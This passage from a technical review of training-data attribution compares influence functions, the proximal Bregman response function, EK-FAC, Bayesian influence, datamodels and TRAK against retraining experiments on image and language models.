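For the two linearised networks, Sun and Valaee compared the estimated parameters with the retrained ones, and the estimated model's accuracy on the removed images with the retrained model's. The relative distance between the parameters was small, and the accuracies agreed closely. The standard calculation, with one row per parameter, was about as accurate but slower at every percentage. For the infinitely wide networks, they compared the changes in output and loss at ten test images and found the estimates accurate. They plot these errors but do not tabulate them.

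With squared error, the agreement in outputs follows from the algebra, so those experiments mainly check the implementation. The cross-entropy experiments do test the Newton step, and removing half the data is a much harder test than removing one example. But in all four cases, "retraining" meant refitting a model with a fixed kernel, so the results don't show how well the linear approximation describes an ordinary network.

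Sun and Valaee trained a network with two hidden layers of 2,048 neurons on 10,000 MNIST images of 3s and 8s. A stronger penalty kept the network closer to its linearisation throughout training and made the removal estimates more accurate, but it also lowered test accuracy. The method is therefore most reliable for networks that stay near their reference parameters, though their lower accuracy may make them less useful.

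### What a copy of the outputs can't show

Suppose a model predicts the mean $\bar y$ of ten measurements, and a surrogate is fitted to the model's ten outputs, which all equal $\bar y$. Removing one data point and refitting the surrogate leaves its prediction at $\bar y$, because the removed measurement $y_i$ still affects the other nine outputs. Retraining the model on the other nine measurements would change its prediction by $(\bar y-y_i)/9$.

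Yeh and colleagues' refit has the same problem. The original network's logits are an exact linear function of its last-layer features. If the remaining images still span the feature space, a close copy fitted without image $i$ has almost the same last layer as the original. The refit therefore gives almost no information about how the network would change if it were retrained without image $i$.

Matching the network's outputs doesn't determine how much each training example contributed either. If two training images have identical features, weights of 1 and 0 give the same predictions as weights of 0.5 and 0.5. Tsai and colleagues show more generally that different weights can define the same surrogate when the kernel matrix is not invertible, which happens with the last-layer kernel whenever there are more training examples than features. The penalty selects one set of weights, but even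 a perfect match with the network would not be evidence for that set over others that give the same predictions.

A good match between the surrogate and the network shows that the frozen features are enough to reproduce the network's behaviour on the inputs tested. Engel and colleagues fit the surrogate to the labels, so one can also refit it without a given example and see how the last stage of the prediction depends on that example's label. The kernel still comes from a network trained on that example, so finding out how the features would have differed without it requires retraining the whole network.

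## Deep networks retrained without one example

Koh and Liang reported that influence functions worked in one neural network, a convolutional network with 2,600 parameters. Basu and colleagues then tested larger networks and got mostly poor results, which gave influence functions a reputation for failing in deep learning. Later researchers disputed what those results meant, partly because of how the networks had been retrained.

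### The experiments of Basu and colleagues

Basu and colleagues chose a test example, estimated the influence of the training examples on its loss, and retrained the network with one training example removed at a time, usually one with a large estimate compared with the rest. Following Koh and Liang, they used a warm start, which means they continued training from the trained weights for a short time without the example, instead of retraining from new random weights.

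Their smallest network classified flowers in Iris, a dataset of 150 plants with four measurements each. It had one hidden layer of five neurons, so they could compute and invert the exact Hessian. They trained it for 60,000 steps, then for 7,500 more after each removal, and scored the estimates on the most influential sixth of the training set.

The Spearman correlation between the influence estimates and the retraining results was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 neurons lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and increasing the depth to eight layers also lowered it considerably. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, a measure of the loss's sharpest curvature, grew with depth. Basu and colleagues suggested that high curvature makes the influence function's linear approximation less accurate. In one deeper network, raising the weight decay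 from 0.03 to 0.075 reduced the curvature and raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.72.

They retrained the larger networks without each of the 40 most influential training images in turn, for 6% of the original number of steps. The table gives Spearman correlations for the test image with the highest loss and one with a median loss. Where they used weight decay, they set it to 0.001.

| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | MNIST, highest loss, no decay | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss, no decay |
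|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.35 | – | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

The small networks at the top generally did better than the deep ones at the bottom. Weight decay helped every network on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 three of the five networks scored higher without it. Each correlation comes from one test image and 40 removals. With 40 points, a correlation below about 0.31 can't be distinguished from zero at the usual 5% level, so most of the MNIST results for the deep networks show only that any agreement was weak.

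For the small convolutional network, trained on a tenth of MNIST, the estimates were accurate for the 100 most influential training images but much worse for 100 images at the 30th percentile of influence. Even among the most influential images, the Spearman correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image.

In the largest experiment, Basu and colleagues trained a ResNet50 on ImageNet's 1.2 million images. For each of two test images, they removed the 50 training images ranked most influential, one at a time, and trained for two more epochs (passes through the data) after each removal. The correlations between the estimates and the results of retraining were all below 0.15. The images ranked most influential for a photograph of a kit fox still included a red wolf, a dingo and a basenji. A list can therefore look sensible even when the estimates don't predict the results of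 retraining.

Basu and colleagues then trained the network for two more epochs with nothing removed. The loss on one test image fell by 0.679 and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. Changes of this size could easily hide the effect of removing one of 1.2 million images. They concluded that their retraining results were themselves unreliable at this scale and suggested removing groups of images instead.

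### Five sources of disagreement

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) divided the difference between influence-function estimates and retraining into five parts. They started with retraining from scratch and changed the procedure one step at a time until it became the influence function, measuring how much the network's outputs changed at each step.

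- The warm-start gap is the difference between retraining from the original random weights (a cold start) and continuing from the trained ones. Because a network's loss has many minima, the two runs can end at different ones.
- The proximity gap comes from damping, which has the same effect as penalising the distance from the trained weights, so the estimate describes a network that can't move far from them.
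- The non-convergence gap appears when training stops before the loss reaches a minimum. Continuing without one example then also improves the fit to all the others, which has nothing to do with the removal.
- The linearisation error comes from replacing the network's outputs with a linear approximation around the trained weights and the loss with a quadratic or linear one.
- The solver error comes from computing the product with the inverse matrix only approximately.

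For each of a range of models, Bae and colleagues removed 20 randomly chosen training examples, one at a time. The table gives the average distance between outputs on the training set for some of these models. The MNIST autoencoder learned to reconstruct images, and the transformer was a small two-layer language model. The two convolutional networks, VGG13 and ResNet-20, were trained on a tenth of MNIST.

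| Model and data | Warm-start gap | Proximity gap | Non-convergence gap | Linearisation error | Solver error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, cancer data | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Fully connected, FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| VGG13, MNIST | 7.389 | 4.872 | 8.601 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
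| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Transformer, Penn Treebank text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

In every network, the linearisation and solver errors were much smaller than the largest gap. The largest gap was the warm-start gap in the fully connected network and the autoencoder, and the non-convergence gap in the others. The transformer had trained for only 10 epochs because it soon began to overfit, so further training changed it a lot.

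For a fully connected network on MNIST, longer training reduced the non-convergence gap, and stronger weight decay reduced all five parts. More damping reduced the linearisation and solver errors but increased the proximity gap. The study found no strong relationship with depth, unlike Basu and colleagues.

### The proximal Bregman response function

Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions accurately estimate something other than the result of retraining. They called it the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It describes how the trained weights $\theta^s$ would change if we raised the loss on one example while keeping the network's other predictions, and its weights, close to what they were. The new weights minimise

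$$\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n D_j\big(f(x_j,\theta),\,f(x_j,\theta^s)\big)-\frac1n L(z_i,\theta)+\frac\lambda2\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2.$$

The middle term cancels example $i$'s share of the average training loss. The last term is the damping penalty. $D_j$ is the Bregman divergence, which measures how far the output on example $j$ has moved. If $\ell_j(u)$ is the loss on example $j$ when the network outputs $u$, then

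$$D_j(u,v)=\ell_j(u)-\ell_j(v)-\nabla\ell_j(v)^\top(u-v).$$

For the squared loss $\frac12(u-y_j)^2$, this is $\frac12(u-v)^2$, which doesn't depend on the label $y_j$. The network is therefore in effect training on its own earlier predictions. The same is true for cross-entropy, with the earlier class probabilities as targets. So the trained weights are already optimal before the middle term is added, even if training stopped early.

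The influence function follows from this objective in one step. Let $\delta=\theta-\theta^s$ and make the outputs linear in $\delta$. To second order, the average divergence is then $\frac12\delta^\top G\delta$, where $G$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix. Replacing $L(z_i,\theta)$ by its linear approximation and setting the gradient to zero gives

$$(G+\lambda I)\,\delta=\frac1n\nabla L(z_i,\theta^s).$$

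Solving for $\delta$ and multiplying by the gradient of the measured output gives the damped influence function.

Fitting a single number to ten measurements shows how the PBRF differs from retraining. Suppose the measurements have a mean of 5, training stops early at 4, and we remove a measurement of 8. The other nine have a mean of 4.67, so retraining to convergence from a warm start raises the fit from 4 to 4.67. This increase comes entirely from the extra training, not from removing the measurement. With $\lambda=0$, the PBRF gives a change of −0.44 and the influence function gives −0.40. The true effect is −0.33 when the fits with and without the measurement are both trained to convergence.

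The difference between −0.44 and −0.40 is the leverage error, part of what Bae and colleagues call linearisation error. For kernel ridge regression trained to its minimum, with the same penalty in both objectives, the PBRF equals the leave-one-out effect exactly.

They next compared the influence function's estimates of changes in test loss with the changes given by the PBRF and by both kinds of retraining. The table gives Spearman correlations for networks trained on a tenth of MNIST.

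| Network | Cold-start retraining | Warm-start retraining | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

None of the cold-start correlations can be distinguished from zero with 20 removals. The estimates look worse here than in the study by Basu and colleagues, but the images removed here were chosen at random, and most of them probably had small effects.

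The influence function is a linear approximation to the PBRF, so a high correlation between the two mainly shows that the approximation and the solver worked well. It is not evidence that influence functions predict retraining, because the PBRF keeps the predictions close to those of a network that trained on the removed example.

The cold-start comparison was also harsher than a test of the fixed-seed leave-one-out effect needs to be. The retrained network ran for one and a half times as many epochs as the original, so the change in its outputs included the effect of longer training. In an additional experiment, Bae and colleagues addressed this problem for warm starts by continuing training twice, once with all the data and once without the example, and using the difference between the two sets of weights. In the ten-measurement example, this gives $4.67-5=-0.33$, the correct effect. For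 fully connected networks, the table gives Pearson correlations between the influence function's estimates, computed with the Hessian, and the results of each kind of retraining. Concrete and Energy are small regression datasets.

| Dataset | Warm start, one run | Warm start, difference between two runs | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| Energy | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| MNIST | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
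| FashionMNIST | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.91 |

Subtracting the effect of longer training therefore removed much of the apparent failure of influence functions in these small networks. This result is better evidence for influence functions than the match with the PBRF, because it comes from training with and without the example. But both runs started from the trained weights, so the experiment doesn't show how the network would have turned out if it had never seen the example.

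Bae and colleagues argue that many uses don't require knowing how a network would change if it were retrained without an example. When they gave random labels to a tenth of the training images in a subset of MNIST, checking the 20% of images with the highest proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) scores found over 80% of the wrong labels. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) and *Steering by Influence* (2026) also interpret the damped influence function as an estimate of the PBRF.

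### The reply on fragility

In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues argued that the tests may have caused much of the apparent fragility. They repeated the Iris experiment 50 times and found no statistically significant effect of width or depth on the Spearman correlation, even though the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian grew with both. They therefore rejected high curvature as the explanation for poor estimates.

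The repetition is an improvement, since Basu and colleagues reported no statistical tests of these trends. But the new experiment was easier because Epifano and colleagues retrained only the last layer after each removal and computed influence from that layer's gradients alone. With the earlier layers frozen, retraining is a convex problem like logistic regression, however deep the network is, so the result can't rule out an effect of depth when every layer is retrained. Epifano and colleagues also removed the training examples with the highest loss instead of those with the largest estimated influence.

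Their second criticism concerns Spearman correlation. They plotted the estimates for an Iris network and an MNIST network that both had an absolute Spearman correlation of about 0.85. The estimates followed the true changes closely for Iris, apart from scale, but differed substantially for MNIST. Spearman correlation can therefore make bad estimates look good, which is a good reason to report Pearson correlation and plot the data as well. This doesn't explain why the results for deep networks were poor. Basu and colleagues also reported Pearson correlations, and these were low for the deep networks on MNIST too.

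The criticism of warm starts is stronger. Epifano and colleagues plotted the test loss during retraining and found that it settled smoothly on Iris but jumped sharply on MNIST, which suggests that the MNIST network had left its original minimum. Basu and colleagues had defended warm starts by showing that they gave similar parameters and correlations to cold starts in their own check. That check can't justify warm starts on ImageNet, where training for two more epochs on the full dataset changed one test loss by 0.679.

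Removing one example also has a smaller effect in a larger dataset, because each example has a weight of $1/n$ in the average loss, which is about 0.0067 for Iris and 0.000017 for MNIST. If the true effects make up a tenth of the variance in the measured changes and the rest is unrelated noise, even perfect estimates would have an expected Pearson correlation of only about 0.32 with the measured changes. A low correlation can therefore come from noisy retraining, bad estimates or both.

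On larger networks, Epifano and colleagues obtained much the same results as Basu and colleagues. They tested a small fully connected network, LeNet and VGG13 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using weight decay throughout and repeating each experiment ten times. The correlation between the influence estimates and the retraining results was significant only for the small fully connected network on MNIST.

Their criticism weakens the claim that depth or curvature causes the failures, and it makes the ImageNet result uninformative. It does not show that influence functions predict the results of retraining in large networks, nor does it undermine the good results on Iris and the small convolutional network. The theory of very wide networks also gives an independent reason to expect weak regularisation to cause errors.

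### Better approximations of the curvature

The solver error in these experiments was small partly because Bae and colleagues ran LiSSA, the random method Koh and Liang used for inverse-Hessian products, for 5,000 or 10,000 steps and repeated it five times. Zhu and Cangelosi note that LiSSA often needs thousands of steps and that each step takes at least as much computation as a gradient. For larger models, researchers often use EK-FAC, an approximation that analyses the curvature once and reuses the result for every test example.

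EK-FAC builds on an older method, K-FAC, which ignores interactions between layers and treats each layer separately. Let $a$ be the list of inputs to a layer and $g$ the gradient with respect to its outputs before the activation function. The gradient for each weight is one entry of $a$ times one entry of $g$, so the layer's block of the Gauss-Newton matrix is an average of Kronecker products. (A Kronecker product, written $\otimes$, multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of another.) K-FAC replaces the average of the products with the product of the averages:

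$$G_{\text{layer}}=\mathbb{E}\big[aa^\top\otimes gg^\top\big]\approx\mathbb{E}\big[aa^\top\big]\otimes\mathbb{E}\big[gg^\top\big].$$

The two matrices on the right are small enough to invert separately. A layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs has about a million weights, so its full block has about a trillion entries, while the two smaller matrices have about two million in total.

The approximation would be exact if $aa^\top$ and $gg^\top$ were uncorrelated, which they generally aren't. EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but corrects the eigenvalues. It projects the gradients onto each eigenvector and measures their average squared size there. If the columns of $Q$ are the eigenvectors and the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ holds the corrected eigenvalues, the inverse product for a vector $v$ is

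$$(G_{\text{layer}}+\lambda I)^{-1}v\approx Q(\Lambda+\lambda I)^{-1}Q^\top v.$$

In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong and Mlodozeniec (2025) found that better approximations of the Hessian consistently gave better influence scores. This was not guaranteed, because the influence function's assumptions don't hold for deep networks. They also measured the effect of each simplification separately and found that most of the error came from K-FAC's eigenvalues, which EK-FAC corrects. The choice of approximation can therefore matter a great deal, even though solver error was small in the earlier experiments with LiSSA.

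### Influence without a Hessian

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates influence without the inverse matrix. The method randomly shifts the trained network's weights and records which losses rise and fall together. If a training example's loss tends to rise when the test loss rises, the method estimates that removing the example would increase the test loss.

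The random weights $\theta$ come from a probability distribution centred on the trained weights $\theta^s$, with density proportional to

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_{j=1}^n L(z_j,\theta)-\frac\gamma2\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2\Big).$$

Weights with a low training loss are more likely, and $\gamma$ keeps them close to the trained network. Reducing the weight of example $i$ in the sum changes the average of any output $f$ at a rate equal to the covariance between that output and the example's loss. The estimated effect of removal is therefore

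$$\hat\Delta_i(z)=\mathrm{Cov}\big(L(z_i,\theta),\,f(z,\theta)\big).$$

Kreer and colleagues draw the weights by taking gradient steps on small batches, adding Gaussian noise and pulling the weights back towards $\theta^s$. After each draw, they compute the loss on each training and test example of interest. The method doesn't need a separate gradient for each example and works for any network whose loss has a gradient, whereas the version of EK-FAC they compare against covers only linear and two-dimensional convolutional layers.

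If the total loss is quadratic around its minimum, the distribution is Gaussian with covariance $(H+\gamma I)^{-1}$, where $H$ is now the Hessian of the summed loss. The two quantities whose covariance is taken are roughly linear for small movements, so the formula becomes the damped influence function. In general, the formula also accounts for the shape of the loss beyond its slope and curvature, but it is still a linear estimate of the effect of lowering the example's weight from 1 to 0. Applied to the prediction of kernel ridge regression, with $\gamma$ as the ridge penalty, it gives $-a_i(x)\,r_i$, which again omits the leverage.

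Kreer and colleagues tested the Bayesian method by retraining ResNet-9, a network with about 2 million parameters, on random subsets of CIFAR-10. They scored the estimates with the LDS and repeated the experiment five times. The Bayesian method did about as well as EK-FAC, scoring slightly lower on larger sets of training images (within the margin of error) and slightly higher on smaller ones, but EK-FAC was about five times faster. Both methods consistently beat TRAK and a simple comparison of gradients.

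On Pythia-14M, a small language model fine-tuned on text, the Bayesian method scored below EK-FAC. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of sampling weights for language models. The estimate's definition also includes the strength of the pull towards the trained weights and the amount of noise, and there is no established way to choose either.

Each retrained model lacked many examples at once, so these tests don't show how accurately either method predicts the effect of removing one image.

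For larger Pythia models, they compared only speed and memory use. On the largest, the Bayesian method was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC for 400 training sequences and 18 test queries, with similar peak memory. They did not retrain these models, so they did not test how accurate either method is at that size.

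## TRAK on image and text classifiers

TRAK estimates influence in a deep network by treating the trained network as a logistic regression whose inputs are gradients. Park and colleagues designed it as a less compute-intensive substitute for datamodels, which estimate the influence of every training example from the results of thousands of retrainings.

### Datamodels

A datamodel predicts a network's output from a list of the examples it trained on. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, trained networks on $m$ random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ of a training set. For each test example $z$, they then fitted a linear regression from subset membership to the output:

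$$\min_{\beta_0,\beta}\ \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\Big(\beta_0+\sum_{i\in S_j}\beta_i-f(z,\theta(S_j))\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^n|\beta_i|.$$

The weight $\beta_i$ is the predicted gain in output from including example $i$, so the influence estimate for removing it is $\hat\Delta_i(z)=-\beta_i$. The output $f$ is the margin, the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit. The penalty sets many weights to zero, on the assumption that each prediction depends on only a few training examples. With 50,000 weights to fit, a regression without the penalty on 300,000 networks predicted outputs for new subsets less accurately than one on 10,000 networks with a well-chosen penalty.

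For CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 copies of ResNet-9, each on a random half of the images. Each copy took 17 seconds to train on a single graphics processor, so the full set took about 59 processor-days. The same networks can be used for every test image, with only the regression repeated.

On new random halves, the datamodels' predictions had a Pearson correlation above 0.99 with the actual margins, which were averaged over 100 networks per subset. Pooling easy and hard test images makes a high correlation easier to reach, but the predictions were also close to the actual margins for the individual images plotted.

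Ilyas and colleagues also removed between 10 and 1,280 chosen images from the full training set and retrained. The Pearson correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.96, and the Spearman correlation was 0.98. This is a harder test, because the regression was fitted only to results from random halves of the training set. But the correlations pool sets of widely different sizes, so a method can raise its correlation just by predicting that larger sets have larger effects.

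Datamodels can also find small sets of training images that a prediction depends on. For about half of 300 random test images, Ilyas and colleagues estimated that removing 250 or fewer training images would make the model misclassify the test image. When they retrained without the images chosen for each test image, over 90% of the 300 were misclassified.

### Subsampled influence

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, had already used random subsets without a regression. They compared networks that trained on an example with networks that didn't:

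$$\hat\Delta_i(z)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(z,\theta(S))\mid i\notin S\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[f(z,\theta(S))\mid i\in S\big].$$

Here $f$ is 1 if the network classifies $z$ correctly and 0 otherwise. As with the LDS, every network provides information about all $n$ examples, so the number of networks needed for a given precision doesn't grow with $n$.

Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100 and 2,000 on ImageNet, each on a subset of 70% of the data. Their error bound limits the typical error to 3.5 percentage points of accuracy with 4,000 networks and 4.9 with 2,000. This is precise enough to find the strongest effects but far too coarse for typical examples, so the study looked only for pairs in which a training image changed the accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 15 points and the accuracy on itself by at least 25. ImageNet had 1,641 such pairs, involving 1,462 test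 images, of which 1,298 appeared in only one pair.

Datamodels are a regularised version of subsampled influence. In a regression on a single 0-or-1 variable, the slope is the difference between the two group means. When subsets are random, whether one example is included is almost unrelated to whether any other is, so without a penalty each $\beta_i$ is close to the difference in means between subsets with and without example $i$. The penalty shrinks the weights and removes the small ones, which are mostly noise.

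Both methods estimate the average effect of removing an example from a subset, which can differ from the effect of removing it from the full training set. In the section on kernel models, removing one of ten identical examples lowered the prediction by 0.0011. If each of the other nine copies is present with probability one half, removing the tenth lowers the prediction by 0.0074 on average, about seven times as much, because fewer copies remain to make up for its absence.

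To save computation, Feldman and Zhang also tried training one network on all the data, freezing its features and retraining only the last layer on each subset. This version failed completely to detect memorised examples, meaning those that a network classifies correctly only if it has trained on them. Its influence estimates were also much worse. Most of the memorisation had evidently happened in the earlier layers, which suggests that an estimate that takes little computation needs gradients from every layer.

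### From a network to a logistic regression

TRAK begins with the choice of output. If $p(z,\theta)$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class, the output is

$$f(z,\theta)=\log\frac{p(z,\theta)}{1-p(z,\theta)}.$$

With this choice, the cross-entropy loss $-\log p$ equals $\log(1+e^{-f})$, the loss of a two-class logistic regression in which every label is $+1$. This turns a task with 1,000 classes into a single two-class problem and adds almost no computation.

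The loss is now logistic, but $f$ is still a nonlinear function of the weights. TRAK replaces it with the same kind of linear approximation as in the section on very wide networks, but around the final weights $\theta^\star$ instead of the starting ones. This turns the model into a logistic regression with the network's gradients as features and a fixed offset for each example. Its kernel is the empirical NTK at the end of training, which is the "after kernel" in the method's full name, Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel. This step requires one gradient per training example and one per test example. TRAK doesn't need to compute the offsets, because they affect the estimate only through the probabilities, which it takes from the network.

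The gradients are too long to use directly. With ResNet-9's 2 million or so parameters, the regression's Hessian would have about 4 trillion entries. TRAK multiplies each gradient by a random matrix $P$ with $k$ columns of independent Gaussian numbers:

$$\phi(z)=P^\top\nabla f(z,\theta^\star).$$

This random projection roughly preserves the inner products between gradients, apart from a common scale that later cancels. Preserving them is enough because these inner products determine how gradient descent changes the outputs if the gradients stay fixed. With $k=20{,}000$, the value used for CIFAR-10, the matrix has 400 million entries instead of 4 trillion.

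The projection can be a bottleneck. For a model with 300 million parameters and $k=1{,}024$, the matrix $P$ would fill more than a terabyte. Park and colleagues therefore wrote code that generates the entries of $P$ as needed, without storing them. This was over 200 times faster than generating the matrix in blocks.

### The estimate and its average

TRAK next applies the Newton-step estimate derived earlier for logistic regression, with the projected gradients as features. If the rows of $\Phi$ are the projected gradients of the training examples, the Hessian is $\Phi^\top R\,\Phi$, where $R$ is a diagonal matrix with entries $p_j(1-p_j)$. Park and colleagues dropped both $R$ and the denominator $1-h_i$ because neither improved the LDS. What remains is

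$$-(1-p_i)\;\phi(z)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi(z_i).$$

The TRAK estimate is an influence function for the projected model, with the Gauss-Newton matrix for squared loss in place of the Hessian. Building this matrix takes on the order of $nk^2$ operations and inverting it takes on the order of $k^3$, but the same inverse can be used for every test example. Because TRAK uses no damping, the inverse exists only if $k$ is no larger than $n$.

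So far the estimate describes a single network, and training with another seed would give different gradients. TRAK therefore trains $M$ networks on random subsets of the data and averages their estimates. It uses subsets because subsampled influence is also an average of removal effects over random subsets. The formula applies only to examples in a network's own subset, but Park and colleagues let every network score every example because this worked slightly better. They also average the factors $1-p_i$ separately from the rest of the formula, mainly for numerical stability. Using several networks usually adds the most computation, because it repeats every earlier step $M$ times and may require training $M$ networks.

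The last step is soft thresholding, which moves every score towards zero by $\tau$ and sets scores smaller than $\tau$ to exactly zero:

$$\mathcal S(u;\tau)=\mathrm{sign}(u)\,\max(|u|-\tau,\,0).$$

Thresholding the scores is meant to remove noise, since datamodel weights suggest that most training examples have almost no effect on a given prediction. The step takes little computation, but choosing the threshold by cross-validation requires some trained networks for comparison. For CIFAR-10, Park and colleagues reused the networks that had produced the scores when there were at least 20. For ImageNet, they kept 1,000 nonzero scores per test image, because each class has about 1,300 training images. Thresholding helped on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but not on the two-class tasks.

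In the sign convention used here, the complete TRAK estimate is

$$\hat\Delta_i(z)=-\mathcal S\left(\Big[\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M\big(1-p_i^{(m)}\big)\Big]\Big[\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M\phi_m(z)^\top(\Phi_m^\top\Phi_m)^{-1}\phi_m(z_i)\Big];\ \tau\right).$$

When averaged over many networks, TRAK approximates a training example's average effect over seeds, in training sets smaller than the full one. Thresholding limits its use for estimating the effect of removing a single example. On ImageNet, more than 99.9% of the training images get an estimate of exactly zero for any one test image, so TRAK can't rank them.

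### The 2023 tests

Park and colleagues tested TRAK on image and text classifiers, including ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and BERT on QNLI. BERT is a pretrained language model, and the QNLI task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question. They fine-tuned BERT on 50,000 QNLI examples, about half the training set. They also removed a nonlinearity just before BERT's final layer, because it compressed the outputs and lowered the LDS.

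For each task, they drew 100 random halves of the training set and trained five networks on each, or 500 networks in all. They averaged the outputs of each group of five and computed the LDS for 2,000 test examples. The table shows the results, with times for one graphics processor:

| Task | Method | Networks used | Minutes | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TRAK | 20 | 20 | 0.271 |
| CIFAR-10 | Datamodels | 5,000 | 2,500 | 0.199 |
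| CIFAR-10 | TracIn | 20 | 60 | 0.056 |
| CIFAR-10 | Influence function | 1 | 20,000 | 0.037 |
| QNLI | TRAK | 10 | 640 | 0.416 |
| QNLI | Datamodels | 20,000 | 176,000 | 0.344 |
| QNLI | TracIn | 1 | 284 | 0.077 |
| QNLI | Influence function | 1 | 18,000 | 0.114 |

Park and colleagues claimed that TRAK could match datamodels and run 100 to 1,000 times faster. In the table, it is 125 times faster on CIFAR-10 and 275 times faster on QNLI, and it scores higher on both. But datamodels would score higher with more networks, and with enough of them they outperform TRAK, which is why Park and colleagues treated datamodels as the reference for accuracy.

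The comparison with influence functions is less informative. The influence function used a single network, while TRAK averaged 10 or 20. It also used gradients from the last layer only, because including more layers made the solver diverge or run out of memory. When Park and colleagues restricted TRAK to last-layer features, its LDS with 100 networks fell from 0.413 to 0.120 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.589 to 0.195 on QNLI. Much of TRAK's advantage could come from using all the layers and several networks. In the later tests by Kreer and colleagues, influence functions computed with EK-FAC beat TRAK on CIFAR-10.

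An LDS of 0.271 is also a weak correlation. Some of the shortfall from 1 must come from seed noise, which averaging over five networks reduces but doesn't remove.

### The number of dimensions and networks

On CIFAR-2 (the cats and dogs from CIFAR-10), the LDS rose with the projection dimension $k$ and then fell. A larger $k$ preserves inner products better, but it also gives the unpenalised regression more features to fit. Park and colleagues suggest that a small $k$ acts as regularisation. The best $k$ increased with the number of networks, as one would expect if averaging cancels some of the extra noise. On CIFAR-10 with 100 networks, the LDS was still rising, from 0.308 at $k=1{,}000$ to 0.355 at $k=4{,}000$.

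Averaging over more networks made a larger difference. On CIFAR-2, the LDS was 0.096 with one network, 0.203 with five and 0.516 with 100. These figures come from separate experiments whose other settings may differ slightly, but such differences are much too small to explain the increase.

On CIFAR-2, TRAK reached an LDS of 0.499 by averaging the networks' estimates, but only 0.120 by averaging the kernels of 100 networks and then computing one set of estimates. The networks' gradients apparently contain different information, and averaging the kernels loses much of it.

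Training 100 networks may take too much compute. One way Park and colleagues tried to reduce this on CIFAR-10 was to use several checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from each training run. With 100 checkpoints in total, ten runs did almost as well as 100, with an LDS of 0.350 compared with 0.355. Five runs gave 0.329.

Stopping training early also reduced computation, and the gradients were already fairly informative well before training ended. With 100 networks and $k=1{,}000$, the LDS was 0.100 after one epoch, 0.265 after ten and 0.308 after 25.

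### Removing groups of examples

Besides computing the LDS, Park and colleagues tested TRAK by removing groups of training examples that it ranked as important, but never by removing just one example. On CIFAR-10, TRAK with 100 networks was about as good as datamodels with 50,000 at finding sets of training images whose removal causes a misclassification.

Another experiment used CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. Removing the 400 training pairs with the highest TRAK scores, less than 0.5% of the data, lowered the similarity between a test image and its caption by 0.36 on average. Removing the 400 nearest neighbours lowered it by 0.11, and removing the pairs that TracIn ranked highest had no significant effect. The averages cover 100 test pairs, with ten retrainings each, so random variation between training runs is unlikely to explain the difference.

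With mT5, a multilingual language model, Park and colleagues looked for the training texts responsible for 50 facts that the model had learned during fine-tuning. A standard benchmark counts a training text as correct if it states the fact, and on that benchmark TRAK did worse than BM25, a search method based on shared words. Retraining gave the opposite result:

| Texts removed before fine-tuning | Number removed | Drop in accuracy on the 50 facts |
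|---|---|---|
| Highest TRAK scores | 17,914 | 34% |
| Highest BM25 scores | 18,146 | 10% |
| All texts that state the facts, according to the benchmark | 10,780 | 12% |

The model could still answer most of the questions when trained without any of the texts labelled as stating the answer. It may have combined other facts or learned patterns in the wording, and some of the benchmark's labels may be wrong. Finding a text that supports an answer is therefore a different task from finding the texts that caused the model to give it.

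These experiments show that TRAK can find influential groups, but they provide little evidence about its scores for single examples. The closest check was a comparison with datamodels on CIFAR-10, limited to training images with nonzero datamodel weights. The Spearman correlation with those weights was 0.26 for TRAK with 100 networks and 0.19 with 20. It was 0.00 for TracIn and 0.03 for the influence function. Datamodel weights are also noisy estimates, so the correlation with the true effects could be higher or lower. Later papers tested the removal of single examples, and *LoRIF* did so on a small language model.

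### Projecting gradients in large language models

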